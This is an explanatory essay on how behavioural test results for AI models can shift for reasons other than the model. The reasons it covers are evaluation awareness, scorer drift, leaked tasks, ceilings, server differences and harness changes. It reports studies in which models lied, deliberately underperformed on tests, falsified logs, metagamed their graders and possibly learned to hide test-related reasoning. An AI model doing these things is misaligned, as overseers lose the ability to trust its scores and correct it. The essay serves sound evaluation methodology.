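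AuditBench compares tools for investigators, so it doesn't show how many of the 14 behaviours a frozen suite with good records would have caught. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the set alone can't show how often a method wrongly flags a clean model. A later study, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), screened 13 AuditBench models before using them to test its own method. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% interval for how much its rate exceeded that of an ordinary Qwen3-14B had to lie wholly above 20 points. Only seven of the 13 passed. The study's method worked on all seven, but a method that found nothing in one of the other six might have had little to find, so planted failures need to be checked before they are used to test a method.

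The number of planted failures also affects how easily chance could explain a difference between methods. Suppose an auditing agent and a fixed suite search the same 20 models, and the agent finds eight failures that the suite misses while the suite finds two that the agent misses. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. With 40 models and a split of 16 to 4, that probability would be about 1%.

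Somebody has to think of a planted failure before it can be tested, and a larger sample doesn't fix this weakness. Real incidents avoid it. For example, OpenAI could run its old April 2025 suite on both versions of GPT-4o, keep every reply, and ask readers what had changed. But human readers and judge models may already know about the incident and look for flattery, so a fair test would need a recent incident that the developer hadn't yet made public.

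## Whether an old test measures the same thing in a new model

Comparing a newer model with a behavioural baseline is informative only if the old test suite still measures what it measured before. A score could fall from 90% to 80% because the scorer or the server changed, or because the new model recognises the test, yet testers will usually conclude that the model behaves differently.

Psychologists who design tests for people call this property measurement invariance. A test has it if two people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic question about cricket scores fails the requirement, because pupils who don't know the rules will do worse than equally able pupils who do. For models, let θ be the tendency that the tester wants to measure, such as how often a model heeds warnings in real use. The test is invariant if

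P(score | θ, reference model) = P(score | θ, candidate model).

A simpler version treats each measured rate as the true rate r plus a bias b. For the candidate, these are r′ and b′, and

measured shift = (r′ − r) + (b′ − b).

Even a large bias does not distort the comparison if it is the same for both models. But the scores reveal only the sum of the two brackets, so the tester needs other evidence that the second bracket is zero.

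### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, is the hardest of these biases to control because it changes with the model. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported results from an experimental stage of training OpenAI's o3 that contained no alignment tasks. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. If a developer had used an early checkpoint as the reference and a late one as the candidate, then in about a fifth of the tests the two would have had different beliefs about whether they were being tested.

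*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a later OpenAI study of the same training, found that these remarks never appeared in capability tests. It mainly examines a broader habit, metagaming, or reasoning about how someone grades or monitors a task, from outside the story the task presents. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will run on its code is metagaming, even if it takes no position on whether the task is real. Metagaming increased in both alignment and capability tests, including one where the model's reasoning had not become longer.

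Measurements of awareness can also fail to be invariant. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading it, which researchers noticed only by reading a great deal of its reasoning by hand. A search for "test" and "evaluation" would have undercounted awareness in the later checkpoints. A model might also stop writing such thoughts down. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% late in that training stage to 2.7% in the released model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned not to mention the grading.

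### A bias that can run either way

There is evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. In the September 2025 work, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written rule against scheming before they acted. Covert actions, such as lying or deliberately doing badly on a test, fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the training also made the models mention tests more openly. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and less common when they added them. Some of the thirtyfold drop may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests, and OpenAI acknowledged that this might have confounded the results.

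A year later, OpenAI researchers found the opposite bias. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real situations, taken from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones.

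The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads). This makes sense, because a model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's trick will think it should ignore the warning to pass. Those figures show only a correlation, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling it the right objective raised the success rate substantially and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially.

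Two versions of a model that behave identically in real use could score differently on a test if one guesses the test's objective correctly more often. Suppose both versions succeed 61.3% of the time when they guess correctly and 22.8% of the time when they make the opposite guess. If the reference version guesses correctly in 70% of cases, it scores about 50%. A candidate that guesses correctly in only 40% of cases scores about 38%. The developer would see a 12-point drop even though only the model's interpretation of the test has changed.

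A test with such a bias can still rank models correctly. In its December 2026 account, OpenAI says that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing them. If the gap between test and production results were the same for every model, the ranking would not change, but the gaps differed by up to 27 points. The test therefore ranks two models reliably only if their true rates differ by more than their gaps do. The comparison also covered only six models, and Infobae notes that the researchers matched the tests with real cases only approximately. The evidence supports using such a test to tell a much better model from a much worse one, but gives little support to a claim that the latest version is 5 points safer.

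thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, although the two had similar scores on most alignment tests. He argues that similar scores indicate that alignment has got worse, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. That follows if evaluation awareness makes a model look better than it is. But if awareness leads the model to misjudge what a test is for, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study, the newer model could be better aligned than its scores suggest.

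Testers have a few ways to check whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Kaplan had two judge models rate how much each of his questions looked like a test, on a scale from 1 to 7. Answers to the most test-like questions shifted no less than answers to the others, which is some evidence that awareness of being tested did not produce his results. But all his questions are recognisably test-like, so he had no realistic set to compare them with. Comparing test scores with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is more convincing, but the results arrive only after people have started using the model. Replayed conversations give a model fewer clues, though OpenAI warns that inconsistent simulated tool results can still reveal the simulation. A test suite that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and making it more realistic changes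 the suite. Kaplan cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### When the scorer changes

A scorer is often another company's language model, which that company can change without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) describes what may be such a case. An agent chose among 11 ways of prompting a model, such as asking it to work step by step. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than one from a fixed method, and the agent then used the winning methods more often.

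Liu measured how much practice on text tasks changes the methods an agent later prefers for visual tasks. A score of 0 means no effect, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong. In May 2026, eight runs averaged 1.18, and the lowest was 0.74. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same dated version of GPT-4o, and all eight runs scored exactly 0. Liu concluded that an unannounced update to GPT-4o was the only plausible explanation.

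There are good reasons to doubt that a silent update to GPT-4o explains the result. Liu reached GPT-4o through a third-party proxy, which could have altered the requests or sent them to a different model. On 27 June, two new sets of five runs through another intermediary showed strong effects every time, so an update must have been reversed within weeks or affected only one route to the model. It is also suspicious that the agent's preferences changed by exactly zero. The agent chooses its methods partly at random, so its preferences should drift a little even with a poor judge, but they would stay exactly the same if GPT-4o's verdicts had stopped reaching it. Liu excluded another all-zero GPT-4o result as a data artefact. The paper is also inconsistent about whether Liu repeated the test through OpenAI's official service.

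The difference between the two batches is far too large to be chance, so something in the chain changed between May and June. The statistics can't show whether it was GPT-4o, the proxy or Liu's own software, but a tester who relies on stored scores has the same practical problem in each case.

### When scorer bias cancels

Suppose a scorer flags a share s of the real failures and also wrongly flags a share f of the good replies. If a model's true failure rate is p, the scorer will report

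measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

If the same scorer, with the same s and f, judges both models, then

measured shift = (s − f) × (p′ − p).

The table begins with a scorer that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good replies.

| Situation | True rates, reference and candidate | Measured rates | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scorer, no change in the model | 10%, 10% | 12.5%, 12.5% | 0 |
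| Same scorer, twice as many failures | 10%, 20% | 12.5%, 20.0% | +7.5 points |
| Updated scorer wrongly flags only 2%, no change in the model | 10%, 10% | 12.5%, 9.8% | −2.7 points |
| Same scorer, but it catches only 40% of the candidate's failures | 10%, 20% | 12.5%, 12.0% | −0.5 points |

If the model hasn't changed, the bias of an unchanged scorer cancels completely, as in a null test. If the model has changed, the measured shift is in the right direction but too small, here 7.5 points instead of 10. In the third row, the stored baseline came from the old scorer and the candidate's score came from an improved one, so the change of scorer makes the model look better.

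The last row is the most dangerous, because the failure rate has doubled while the score has slightly improved. This could happen if the candidate's mistakes are subtler than the old model's. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel as long as they are the same before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. The example shows that a change can disappear from the score even when only part of it falls within those blind spots. A judge that favours long answers creates a similar problem if the candidate writes more than the old model, because the bias then affects the two models' scores differently even though the judge is unchanged.

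A second judge from a different model family provides a partial check. Kaplan used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade his stored replies and had Kimi-K3 grade 600 of them. If the judges agree, the grades are less likely to reflect a quirk of one judge, but both may miss the same subtle failure.

### Ceilings

A test can also become less informative when models get too good at it. With reasoning on, Kaplan's copy of Qwen trained on correct medical advice gave the aligned answer to 96.6% of the self-interest questions. The smallest shift this test could reliably detect was about 3 points, so it could barely detect an improvement of 3.4 points to a perfect score.

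Declines are also hard to see near a ceiling. If each reply has a safety margin, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a reply is bad when its margin is below zero, then an average margin of 3 makes about 0.1% of replies bad. If the average falls to 2, the rate rises to 2.3%, and if it falls to 1, to 15.9%. Both declines in margin are the same size, but the score drops by about 2 points in the first and 14 in the second. Two models that both score 99.9% on easy questions may therefore differ greatly on harder ones. A test suite with scores near the ceiling can still catch a sudden breakdown, but it is a poor guide to gradual change.

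The remedy is to add harder tasks or more realistic pressure while keeping some of the old tasks. The scorer may also need a finer scale, though this helps only if the replies spread across it. Kaplan used his seven-point scale because a yes-or-no label can't show that a reply is still acceptable but more self-serving than before.

### Differences between servers

Hardware can cause a smaller version of the same problem. Scores differed by about 3 points between Kaplan's servers. He measured several fine-tuned copies on different servers from the copy he compared them with, and he warns against counting a difference of that size in those comparisons as drift. The 8.7-point fall at the 90% dose is well outside that range, but a 2-point fall could come from the servers alone.

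More questions don't remove this variation, because every question in a run uses the same server. Suppose a comparison has a standard error of 1.14 points, which gives a minimum detectable shift of 3.2. If each server adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error for two models on different servers becomes

√(1.14² + 1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.4.

The minimum detectable shift more than doubles, to 6.7 points. A stored baseline has this extra uncertainty unless the tester can recreate the original conditions.

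### Leaked tasks

A model may have seen a test's questions or answers during training, especially if the test is public. Suppose a candidate model passes 60% of the tasks it hasn't seen and 95% of those it has. If 20 of the suite's 100 tasks were in its training data, it scores 67%, which is 7 points higher than an equally capable reference model that saw none of them. Running the suite more times makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the 7-point inflation.

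New tasks of similar difficulty can reveal the leak. If the reference scores 60% on both the old and new tasks, while the candidate scores 67% on the old ones and 60% on the new, the improvement is specific to the old tasks. Without the reference's results, the tester could not rule out that the new tasks were harder.

When a behavioural test leaks, a model can learn what the examiner wants rather than the answer to a question. This can happen even if nobody copies the test's text. OpenAI's study of metagaming points out that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in use into new tests, then work to improve the scores on them. If that process favours models that misbehave only where nobody is watching, the scores will improve more than the behaviour does. Keeping some tasks secret and out of the development process reduces this risk, but outsiders then can't inspect them.

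### Changing the harness to suit a new model

Developers often adjust the harness for a new model because the old instructions or tools no longer suit it, but the two scores then come from different tests. A developer can separate the effects by running both models in both harnesses, as in this invented example:

| Success rate | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 62% |
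| New model | 55% | 70% |

The new model is 5 points worse in the old harness and 8 points better in the new one. A customer who switches to both at once gains 10 points. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different changes, and no single number describes the effect of the model alone. The full comparison needs four sets of runs. If the developer can do only two, it is usually better to run both models in the harness that customers will use, provided the old model works properly in it.

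### What each remedy repairs

The most thorough routine remedy is the one that Kaplan advises, which is to run the old model again beside the new one. This roughly doubles the computing cost of each comparison, which is trivial for 180 short questions but expensive for agents. It also leaves several problems untouched:

| Cause of a false shift | Rerun the old model beside the new one | Rescore the old replies | Add fresh tasks and run both models |
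|---|---|---|---|
| Different server or software | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changed scorer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed harness | Yes, if both models use the same one | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Leaked tasks | No | No | Yes, until the new tasks leak |
| Ceiling | No | No | Yes, if they are harder |
| Evaluation awareness | No | No | Only if the models don't recognise them as tests |

Rescoring stored transcripts takes much less computation, since the old model doesn't have to generate new replies. The tester applies the current scorer to both the old and new replies, so a change in the scorer can't explain a difference in scores. This requires complete transcripts, and it can't correct for anything that changed the replies themselves.

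To find out whether the scorer has changed, the tester can keep a set of anchor replies, which are fixed texts with known labels. Suppose the scorer flagged 24 of 200 anchor replies when the tester built the baseline and flags 36 of them today. The texts are identical, so the 6-point rise comes from the scorer. A few changed labels are normal, but a scorer as consistent as Kaplan's would change only about three in 200. Liu describes a similar method by Li, which uses anchors to tell whether the judge or the system under test has drifted, and reports that it identified the source correctly in all 240 trials. Liu also recommends using judges from at least two model families and remeasuring the baseline every month. But subtracting 6 points from the candidate's score would be risky, because the scorer may make different errors on a new model's replies.

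Anchor tasks link successive versions of the suite because they stay in use while the tester replaces the others. Too few anchors make the link imprecise, and old anchors may leak into training data or become so easy that models score near the maximum. An anchor's meaning also has to stay the same. The correct answer to a question about the latest version of a programming library, for example, may be different next year.

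When a tester replaces most of a suite, they should run both the old and new versions for at least one release. Suppose one model scores 80% on the old suite and 70% on the new one, and another scores 60% and 50%. The new suite seems to be 10 points harder, so a candidate's 75% on it would correspond to about 85% on the old one. But if the second model had scored 60% and 58%, the difference between the suites would not be constant, and no simple conversion would be safe. Even a good conversion adds noise. If each average has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between two models tested on the same suite has a standard error of 1.4. If the two models were tested on different suites and are compared through a third model tested on both, the standard error is 2.

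### When the old model has been retired

Once a provider withdraws the old model, a tester can only rescore whatever transcripts survive. Gaps in the record can limit this later work. For example, Liu had not saved the agent's final preferences from May, so the experiment had a second measure of the effect only for June.

It is best to prepare before the old model is withdrawn. A developer can run it one last time on both the current test suite and the planned new one, repeat every task more often than usual, and store the full transcripts and settings. This costs more than an ordinary test, but the results may serve as the reference for years.

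Testers can also keep a control model, ideally one with published weights that no provider can withdraw, and run it alongside every candidate. Suppose the control scored 70% when the tester made the baseline and scores 66% today. Its weights are the same, so the server, harness or scorer has probably changed. A 4-point fall in the candidate's score would then not be evidence of worse behaviour. The control works less well if it is very different from the models under test. For example, a new time limit might stop a long-running agent partway through a task but have no effect on a small chat model.

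If none of these records exist, the tester should start a new series and mark the break, as statistical agencies do when they change how they count unemployment. The old score is then useful only for detecting large shifts. If a different server could account for 3 points and a changed scorer for another 6, a fall of 5 points may have nothing to do with the model. A fall of 30 points would need another cause, but it could still be that the new model has misread the purpose of the test.
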